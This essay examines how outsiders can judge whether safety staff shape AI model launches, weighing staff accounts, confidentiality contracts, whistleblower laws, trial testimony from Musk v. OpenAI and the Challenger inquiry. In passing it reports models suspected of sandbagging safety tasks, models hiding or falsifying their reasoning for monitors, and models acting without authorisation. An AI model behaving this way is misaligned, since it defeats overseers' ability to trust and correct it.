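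Former staff have reasons to be harsh. Someone who has given up a well-paid job may prefer to remember the company as hopeless, because otherwise leaving looks like a mistake. They may also have new work to promote or a new employer that competes with the old one. Leike criticised OpenAI and joined Anthropic later that month, and Adler writes a newsletter about AI. Adler also had a personal stake in the argument over erotica, because OpenAI was proposing to undo a decision he had helped make. These motives are a reason to look for confirmation, but they don't make the accounts false. For example, OpenAI's records would show whether Leike's team got the computing power it asked for.

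Former staff also have reasons to be mild. They may need a reference, have friends on the team, or own shares that would lose value if people believed their criticism. Some decline to explain why they left. William Saunders, who resigned from the Superalignment team in February 2024, at first answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit. A polite farewell message could therefore follow a serious dispute over a launch, and outsiders would have no reason to suspect the dispute.

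Current staff may overstate their influence. An employee who thinks the company is building something dangerous needs to believe that working there makes enough of a difference to justify staying. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Adler, 2025), Adler said the companies justify staying in the race by arguing that a company that gives up its lead also gives up its influence over how AI develops. Employees can reason the same way about their jobs, and keep putting off a risky objection so they will still be there for the next decision. Shah and Nanda also had a reason to make their work sound effective, because they were speaking to people who might apply for jobs. Shah discussed which skills his team found hardest to hire, and Nanda invited engineers to get in touch.

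Employers may also see what staff write before it is published. Shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith published an essay about safety-minded people working at AI companies, and said that Anthropic's communications staff had seen it first. Readers know this only because he disclosed it, and other employees may not disclose similar reviews.

Some current employees criticise their companies' models or plans. According to Transformer, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, wrote that he was "very worried" that GPT-6 Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety tasks it disliked. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down". Both took a risk that former employees don't, so it is easier to believe they meant what they wrote. But Williams's remark was an inference about the model's behaviour,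 and it doesn't show whether anyone had objected to the model's release.

### What two dozen anonymous sources can show

Employees who fear for their jobs can talk to a reporter anonymously. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of November 24, relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. They also said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

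Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Employees who knew what releasing the models could mean told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed pre-training (the first main stage of training) for a recent model to allow for more security.

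The article draws on more than two dozen sources, which is good evidence that the debate exists and that a fair number of people share the fear. It is much weaker evidence of how common the fear is, because these companies employ thousands of people and a reporter looking for worried employees will find some.

Readers also can't tell how many of the sources saw the tests. Someone "familiar with" a debate may have run the experiment, attended a meeting about it or heard about it from a friend, and Mills also spoke to people outside the companies. If 20 sources learned about a frightening result from the same presentation, their agreement adds little to one person's account. Anonymity probably made Mills's sources franker, but it also prevents readers from asking whether they work together, what shares they own and whether they have just lost an argument.

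The fear that executives will choose profits is a prediction, like Coxon's. If the companies never release these models, that won't prove worried staff stopped them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was using a stronger model, Model 2, heavily for internal work and had no plans to release it. The company explained that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If that is true, an outsider who credited staff with keeping Model 2 off the market would be wrong.

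The delay to pre-training is the most specific launch-related claim in the exchange, and it came from a spokesperson answering criticism. Mills did not report which model it affected, how long it lasted or who asked for it. In August, according to Axios, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its own report. By September, Nolan reported, it had taken steps to pause training while it investigated incidents in which its models acted without authorisation. The delay may have been part of that response. Safety staff could have requested it, but so could security engineers or executives frightened by the incidents.

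### What makes an account stronger

Employment dates help readers check whether a speaker was present for a decision. Adler was at OpenAI for the 2021 ban but had left by the 2025 update. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he arrived around May 2026, after the company had decided to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. His statement that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety is therefore not a first-hand account of that decision.

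A document from the time is usually better evidence than a memory, because its author didn't yet know how the launch would turn out. Adler mentions one that may still exist, the analysis of the role-playing game's conversations. A dated copy, and any recommendation his team sent with it, could show whether the team asked for a ban before executives had considered one.

A second witness helps most if that person saw the same event and has different interests. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that people there believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. Marks also wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Both know well what they themselves believe, so their statements strongly support Coxon's claim that people inside the company are afraid.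 Their statements are much weaker evidence for his claim that Anthropic will cut corners, because people can be afraid of a technology and still follow every step of a review. Nanda's praise for Shah's influence is weaker confirmation than OpenAI's partial agreement with Brundage, because Nanda works for Shah, while OpenAI and Brundage were opponents.

An account is easier to believe if giving it went against the speaker's interests. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, while the company was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion. He still had shares in OpenAI, which might benefit from a rival's embarrassment, but he criticised OpenAI as well. If he had wanted only attention, he could have waited until November and kept some of his Anthropic shares. The sacrifice makes it likely that he was sincere, although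 he could still be wrong about what executives will do. He also had little reason to admit that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety unless it was true, because the admission weakened his own warning.

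## What contracts and the law let staff disclose

AI companies limit what staff disclose through two kinds of contract. A nondisclosure agreement bars a person from revealing the company's confidential information, whether or not it makes the company look bad. A non-disparagement agreement bars a person from criticising the company, even if the criticism rests entirely on public facts. Jacob Coxon could publicly accuse Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, but the company could probably have sued him if he had published a model's test results or the minutes of a launch meeting.

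The two contracts affect an account of a launch dispute differently, as these invented statements by a former tester show:

| Statement | Nondisclosure agreement | Non-disparagement agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "The model failed our cyber test, and executives launched it anyway." | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| "We asked for three more weeks of testing, and executives agreed." | Forbids it | Allows it |
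| "Going by the news, the company launches its models too early." | Allows it | Forbids it |
| "The company takes safety seriously." | Allows it | Allows it |

A tester who has signed both can make only the last statement, which is no help in working out who changed a launch.

### OpenAI's exit papers

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). It also forbade them to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. For many people those shares were probably worth millions of dollars.

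One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Until then, outsiders could easily have taken former employees' silence to mean they had no complaints.

Sam Altman responded the next day in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. A few days later, Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on his account. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that made former employees' equity depend on their silence. Vox also found that OpenAI had given some people seven days to sign, although their original contracts had promised 60.

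On May 23 OpenAI reversed the policy. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the ban from its standard exit contract. Quartz reported that the release did not cover people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Getting such a promise takes some bargaining power, so the exception probably applied mostly to senior people, who are also the most likely to have been present when executives decided on a launch.

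On June 4, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that broad confidentiality terms kept them from speaking up. They also objected that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies not to punish employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. OpenAI had not agreed to this in May, when it gave up its power to punish criticism but could still enforce confidentiality.

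On July 1 one or more whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which forbids companies from impeding reports to it. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to give up any reward for whistleblowing and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024).

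Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa obtained a copy of the letter and wrote to Altman on August 1. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had rewritten the agreements and how many employees had asked for permission since 2023 to disclose something to federal authorities. A full answer to the second question would have shown roughly how many disclosures had depended on OpenAI's permission, but would not have counted people who were too afraid to ask.

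Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, though milder ones. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had begun removing the terms in June, that anyone who had signed them could say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

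Companies rarely publish their employees' contracts, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises are the best public guide to the terms in 2026. If both companies have kept them, most people who leave OpenAI can criticise it without losing vested shares, and people who leave Anthropic can criticise its approach to safety. Some of OpenAI's mutual non-disparagement agreements may still be in force, and anyone at either company could have negotiated separate terms.

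### What the reversal left in place

Ordinary confidentiality still covers most of the evidence about a launch, including test results, meeting records and the original planned launch date. Companies have some good reasons for this. A report on how a model broke into well-defended software could help criminals, and a competitor would benefit from knowing a launch date.

The "Right to Warn" signatories made few specific allegations. Kokotajlo's only specific charge in an accompanying newspaper article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer noted that the signatories' agreements could explain why the allegations were so thin. This is plausible, but the allegations would also have been thin if the signatories knew of nothing worse.

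Confidentiality also keeps employees from disclosing their successes. A tester who persuades executives to delay a model by three weeks can't prove it without revealing the original date, the test results and what people said at the meeting. OpenAI's reversal of its ban on criticism didn't help this tester, because the ban had never stopped anyone from describing a success. Only the company can make an exception to confidentiality, as OpenAI did when Saachi Jain explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra to a newspaper.

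Some people break these contracts anyway. In 2018 Christopher Wylie risked a lawsuit for breaking his nondisclosure agreements when he revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from about 50 million Facebook profiles. Several federal inquiries followed. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes Wylie as one of the first, and few, technology whistleblowers to take that risk.

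AI company employees also have a lot of money at stake. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported median total pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, roughly half of it in equity. US courts have not settled whether an employee fired for speaking up can recover unvested shares. Even vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell without the company's cooperation. Vox reported in 2024 that OpenAI had threatened to exclude some former employees from the share sales it organised. A stock market listing would weaken that threat, because shareholders could eventually sell to anyone.

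### What whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws can override these contracts, but only for disclosures about certain subjects to certain recipients. The most relevant US law in force is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It builds on an older state law that protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to investigate.

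SB 53 made more of what AI companies do reportable. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, three months before Newsom signed the bill, that a company could release a model without following its own safety policy, and create a clear risk, without breaking any law. Employees who reported this might have had no protection. SB 53 requires developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and "comply with" it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Such a developer now breaks the law if it breaks its own framework, and any of its employees can report it.

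But the required framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, so Bommasani and colleagues' point still applies to a company's other promises. OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches over deception, for example, might not count as part of its framework.

Some employees can also report a danger when nobody has broken a law. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains which employees and dangers qualify. The employee's job must involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes most safety staff. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human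 oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

These employees can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and SB 53 bars companies from using a contract to stop them. It also requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates and brief the board every quarter. These steps could leave a dated record of an objection and the company's response, but outsiders would not see it. The law does not protect contractors. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, though an employee can also sue.

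The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act, with protection set to begin on August 2, 2026. The EU's AI Office also has its own reporting channel. The directive is broader than SB 53. It covers contractors, and it can protect people who go to the press if officials have failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, and the directive may do little for a San Francisco employee with an American contract.

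The US has no equivalent federal law. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it as in committee in July 2026. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, Sayidali and her co-authors were still urging Congress to improve these proposals before passing them.

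The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties for such a danger. A company could not enforce a nondisclosure agreement against somebody who had made a protected report. Gitau and colleagues object that this helps only people who have already reported, because an employee who believes the contract is binding may never find out that it isn't. They want the bill to ban contract terms that discourage reporting, as the SEC's rule does.

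In October 2026, three members of the House introduced a separate bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies regulated by the Federal Trade Commission (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). Because the commission polices deceptive business practices, the bill might help an employee whose company had lied to its customers about a launch.

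### A launch moved up by two weeks

Suppose a large company in California plans to release a model on June 20. After a rival announces a competing model, the chief executive moves the launch up to June 6. The safety team objects because it needs those two weeks to finish testing the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company's framework lets the chief executive overrule the team, so nobody has broken the law. A tester on the team thinks the public should know.

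The original date, the objection and the unfinished tests are all confidential. The tester could say in general terms that the company rushes its launches, but could not give the example that would make the criticism convincing.

Under SB 53, the tester has no breach to report. A tester who mistakenly believed, with reasonable cause, that the framework required the missing tests would still be protected if they told the attorney general. Otherwise, the tester would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the launch created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The unfinished tests might have supplied evidence of that danger, so the company's haste makes the tester's report harder to justify.

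EU law would not help either, because the company has not broken the AI Act. If Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the tester would no longer need to foresee more than 50 casualties. But the bill covers a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. The chief executive could say that the company had listened to the team and added a filter. Gitau and colleagues warn that employers could use any response, however cosmetic, as a defence, because the bill does not define an appropriate one.

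The Sarbanes-Oxley Act could also protect the tester if the company is publicly traded. It covers employees who report fraud against shareholders, so the tester might have a case if the company had falsely told investors that it finished all its tests. Without a false statement like that, launching early would be a business decision rather than fraud.

The public might not learn anything from even a protected report. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and the attorney general's annual summaries, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Readers could learn from those summaries that employees had made several reports, but not that one team had objected to a launch on June 6.

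The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 resembled this case. Grassley's letter recounts a July 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI's safety team had sped through its tests to meet a launch date the company had set for itself. Employees described the process as "squeezed". The public learned of this because employees talked to reporters, and none of these US laws would have protected them for doing so.

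Objecting inside the company can also be risky. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister within weeks of her objections to adult mode. The company denies any connection, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. California now presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a legally protected report, but telling colleagues that a product is a bad idea generally does not qualify as one.

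Outside testers may have even less protection. The evaluators whom OpenAI invited into the company in November 2026 could see launch disputes directly, but SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation. According to Gitau and colleagues, the federal bill would probably also exclude researchers contracted by an evaluation organisation rather than by the AI company.

If the safety team wins and the company keeps the June 20 date, the tester has no breach to report, and no danger either, because the team had time to deal with it. None of these laws would then protect the tester for disclosing what happened. The proposed amendments would not change that, since whistleblower laws are meant to expose wrongdoing and danger, not to help outsiders work out who deserves credit.

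### Which way the silence biases the record

A non-disparagement agreement hides safety staff's losses more than their wins, because it allows praise. By itself, it should make them look more successful than they are. Whistleblower laws have a weak opposite effect, since the few accounts they protect are mostly about losses, though these usually go to officials rather than the public. Confidentiality obligations formally cover wins and losses equally, but the company can waive them for the stories it likes, and angry employees can leak the others.

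OpenAI's reversal in May 2024 freed former employees to criticise the company. It is hard to tell from what followed whether the exit papers had been hiding complaints. The "Right to Warn" letter and the report on the GPT-4o tests came out within two months, but the Vox stories had also made reporters more interested in OpenAI and may have made its employees angrier, so these complaints might have come out anyway. Some of the people who complained had never signed the papers.

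Even if nothing else had changed, comparing public complaints before and after the reversal would answer only part of the question. Suppose former employees made four public complaints about launches in the year before and eight in the year after. The exit papers would then have suppressed about half of the complaints that people were otherwise willing to make. Outsiders still wouldn't know how many lost launch disputes remained confidential, or how many disputes staff had won, because the reversal didn't free anyone to describe the wins.

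Nobody can therefore determine the overall direction of the bias from public accounts alone. That would require a set of disputes that became known for reasons unrelated to who won them.

The effect of this silence on attribution is clearer in the cases that become public. Companies rarely name the employees behind a delay, whereas staff who describe a loss have good reason to mention their own objection. Even if the public heard about wins and losses in the right proportions, it could still give safety staff too little credit, because their part in the losses would be easier to see than their part in the wins.

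## What sworn testimony and internal documents have shown

A confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from answering questions in a lawsuit. In a US civil case, each side can demand documents from the other and question people before trial in recorded sessions called depositions. Each side can also summon former employees who have promised never to discuss their work. Witnesses have to answer even when the questions involve trade secrets, though a judge may keep those secrets out of the public record.

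Under US federal law, a witness who lies under oath about something that matters to the case can face up to five years in prison. But prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges over civil lawsuits, and misremembering is not a crime. Cross-examination probably does more to keep testimony accurate. A former employee talking to a reporter can leave out whatever weakens their story, but when they testify, the opposing lawyer, who may have their old emails, will ask about it.

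Courts also filter out some of the second-hand claims that readers of an interview must spot for themselves. Witnesses can generally testify only about what they know first-hand, and the rule against hearsay excludes much of what colleagues told them. An exception lets a witness repeat what the opposing party said, so in a lawsuit against a chief executive, for example, a former colleague can tell the court what the chief executive said about a launch.

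Legal advice is harder to obtain because a company can often refuse to reveal what its lawyers told its executives. That might include advice on whether a model needed a safety review.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Most of the sworn testimony about AI launches comes from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its rival xAI, accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in April 2026 in federal court in Oakland, California, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

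On May 18, a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims, DW reported. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a factual matter and the jury had substantial evidence for its finding.

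The case ended before the jurors could weigh its merits, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* pointed out. So neither the jury nor the judge decided whether the witnesses' public testimony about OpenAI's safety reviews was accurate.

Safety was also a side issue. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" and instructed them not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. Launch reviews came up mainly because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest and that OpenAI had neglected its mission. To do that, they only had to show that somebody had skipped a review or tried to, so they had little need to ask what the review would have achieved.

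### GPT-4 in India

The first episode concerns a test that Microsoft ran in 2022, before the public had heard of GPT-4. On November 23 of that year, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had told them "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the complaint three months later, after Sydney had become notorious for a disturbing conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose in Microsoft's new version of Bing. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled those that Roose and others had received.

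Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Outsiders therefore had no reason to ask whether anyone had reviewed GPT-4 before Indian users tried it.

Daniel Kokotajlo raised the question in June 2024, with the charge about Bing that he made alongside the "Right to Warn" letter. In the full New York Times article, which the NZ Herald republished, the charge consists of three claims, and the evidence for them differs:

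- Some OpenAI employees believed that the Bing test in India used an unreleased version of GPT-4.
- Microsoft had not obtained approval from the deployment safety board that it shared with OpenAI. Kokotajlo said that he had been told this.
- The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecasting, so he was passing on what colleagues believed and said. A court might have excluded much of it as hearsay. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, gave the company's denial, saying that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

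In 2024, readers had a second-hand allegation and an official denial from Microsoft, which turned out to be wrong. In 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey wrote in a book about OpenAI that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint panel's approval and that Altman had not told OpenAI's board, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a similar account in The New Yorker, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If Madhyamam has the order of events right, Microsoft's denial stood for almost two years.

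Shaw may not have known that he was wrong. Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India since 2020, and a spokesperson could have confused the older tests with the one in 2022. Microsoft had also written in a statement of its safety policies that it and OpenAI had used their joint review process on GPT-4, which could be true even if the review came after the Indian test. But in the same statement, Microsoft describes the process as a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", and a test on members of the public who didn't know about it would seem to count as either.

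Rosie Campbell, called by Musk's lawyers, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the deployment safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. This was the first well-reported account of the episode in open court. Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of human-level AI, until the company dissolved the team in 2024.

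She also said that the model did not present a huge risk. She was worried about the precedent, because OpenAI would need reliable habits once its models became more powerful. Her account made the incident sound less alarming than Musk's side might have liked, so she probably believed it.

Her concessions under cross-examination had little to do with India. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that the company's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than xAI's. TechCrunch also reported that she acknowledged OpenAI would probably need significant funding to build AGI. In the Piedmont Exedra's different account of what seems to be the same exchange, she said that computing power was necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Most people learn about testimony from articles like these, so what they know depends on which parts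 of an answer a reporter includes.

Neither outlet reported that OpenAI's lawyers challenged her on the Indian test. This only weakly supports her account, since lawyers with limited time may ignore a true statement, or a false one that does them little harm. She worked at OpenAI when the test took place, but neither outlet reported that she took part in the board's reviews.

By the end of the trial, Kokotajlo's first two claims had good support, but the third still rested mostly on what he had heard. The third claim is also compatible with Shaw's statement that reviewers had approved the 2023 release, because a panel has no reason to stop the rollout of a product it has approved. Kokotajlo thought that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the board, "rarely seemed to slow anything down", and he might have described an approval as a failure to act.

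### The exemption that Altman described

The second episode came out in a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, which the jury watched on May 6, 2026. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, The Verge).

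Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer. She testified that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing".

Press accounts differ on whether GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, went through the board. Murati testified that, to be safe, she made sure it did. Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review, and someone who read only the Piedmont Exedra's report of that day would conclude that it had skipped the board.

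Murati's version is the better evidence because she was describing her own actions under oath. Molo's version is not itself evidence, because it was part of a question to an expert witness, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who answered on the assumption that Molo would prove his facts. If Murati meant GPT-4 Turbo, which seems likely, the board did review it.

She knows firsthand what Altman and Kwon each told her, and she noticed at the time that they disagreed. She was not present for anything the legal department may have told Altman. He could have invented the exemption or misunderstood a lawyer's remark about some other requirement. A written exchange between Altman and the legal department would show which happened, though OpenAI might be able to withhold it as legal advice.

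Murati also had reasons to present herself well. She now runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI, and in the story she is the careful executive who insisted on the rules. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, concluded that the documents Murati produced about Altman's dismissal in November 2023 "mostly confuse her own story". But she was not trying to get Altman removed. She called her criticism "completely management related", and she criticised the directors who had fired him, saying the company had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

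Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit as a whole by saying Musk wanted to undermine a competitor. When Altman testified, Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Murati and others to attack his honesty. Altman said Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, Axios reported. Altman may be right, but Musk's motives have no bearing on what Altman told Murati about the legal department.

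Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo to the directors before they fired Altman, accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever said in his deposition that much of the material had come from Murati, so although the memo seems to support her, it isn't independent of her.

### What the reviews changed

Sworn testimony is useful for ruling out causes. If the deployment safety board did not know about the Indian test until it was under way, the board cannot have influenced how Microsoft set it up. Similarly, according to TechCrunch, Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the decision to launch ChatGPT in November 2022, so they could not have delayed a launch they did not know about.

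Both episodes reveal much less about how a review changed, or would have changed, a product. In the Indian case, a review beforehand would have changed the test only if the board had found a problem and Microsoft had then acted on it. Campbell's view that the model posed no huge risk suggests that the board might have approved it unchanged. The support forum complaint about the chatbot calling users doomed suggests that there was at least a quality problem to find, but reviewers looking for dangerous abilities might not have tested how it spoke to users.

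It is also unclear whether Microsoft would have listened to the joint board. According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker investigation, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. The summary does not identify who at OpenAI gave the advice. If it was safety staff, Microsoft overruled their objection, which suggests that one from the board might have failed too. But Microsoft's own people sat on the board, and Microsoft could dismiss a partner's advice more easily than a refusal by a panel it had helped create.

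Murati testified that the chief executive said a review was unnecessary, that she checked, and that the review took place. So she probably caused the review, unless Kwon or a board member would have noticed the omission in time. This is one of the clearest attributions in the public record of any AI company, but Murati was the chief technology officer, not safety staff, and she caused only a meeting or a set of reports. If the board then approved the model as it was, the review changed nothing about the launch. If the board asked for another filter, Murati and the reviewers would share the credit.

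A third incident might have been more revealing. According to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. OpenAI may have shipped the other two without approval, altered them until the panel agreed, or dropped them, and knowing which would be good evidence of the panel's power. As with GPT-4 Turbo, people have retold the story as evidence about Altman's honesty, for which the fate of the two enhancements hardly matters.

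Neither side at the trial had much reason to fill these gaps. A review that had forced OpenAI to fix a model would have shown the safety process working, which Musk's lawyers did not want. OpenAI's lawyers might have welcomed such an example, but asking Murati for one would have kept the jury's attention on the exemption. Schizer testified that directors could not accept a chief executive skipping a review and misleading colleagues about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. "What matters is the process issue," he said. He was right about a board's duties, but measuring the influence of safety staff requires knowing the results of the reviews.

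### The night before the Challenger launch

The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows how good this kind of evidence can be. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals. A presidential commission led by former secretary of state William Rogers found that, the evening before, engineers had warned against the launch.

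The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters. On a conference call with NASA, they presented charts on the seals and recommended against launching if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. The forecast was far below that. NASA's managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, challenged the reasoning. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

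Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk among themselves for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and the other managers agreed to recommend launching, and Thiokol faxed a signed statement to NASA. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against the views of its own engineers.

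This record contains almost everything that the two OpenAI episodes lack. The engineers made a specific written recommendation before the launch. The commission could identify who reversed it and roughly when, and it heard from people at both organisations who had been on the call. It also had older documents, including a memo from six months earlier in which Boisjoly warned his managers that a failure of the seals could kill people, so he could not have made up his concern afterwards.

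Unusually, the record contains direct evidence of what would have happened if the engineers' advice had stood. Hardy said before the launch that he would not go against Thiokol's advice. If he meant it, the engineers' objection would have stopped the launch that morning had Thiokol's managers not reversed it. The commission also judged it highly unlikely that more senior NASA officials, who had not heard about the engineers' advice, would have launched if they had known all the facts. But those officials testified after seven people had died, when few of them would have said that they would have launched anyway.

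For GPT-4 Turbo, the equivalent would be a dated recommendation from the deployment safety board's reviewers, a record of who accepted or rejected it, and a remark Altman made beforehand about what he would do if they said no. With those, an outsider could tell whether the review that Murati secured made any difference.

Even a record this complete did not end the argument over motives. The commission put much of the blame on pressure to launch and poor communication. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the same documents, argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had broken no rules. In her view, they and the engineers had gradually come to treat damage to the seals as normal because flight after flight had returned safely despite it. Vaughan and the commission did agree on who said what on the call, but nobody can establish that much about most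 AI launches.

### Which disputes reach a witness stand

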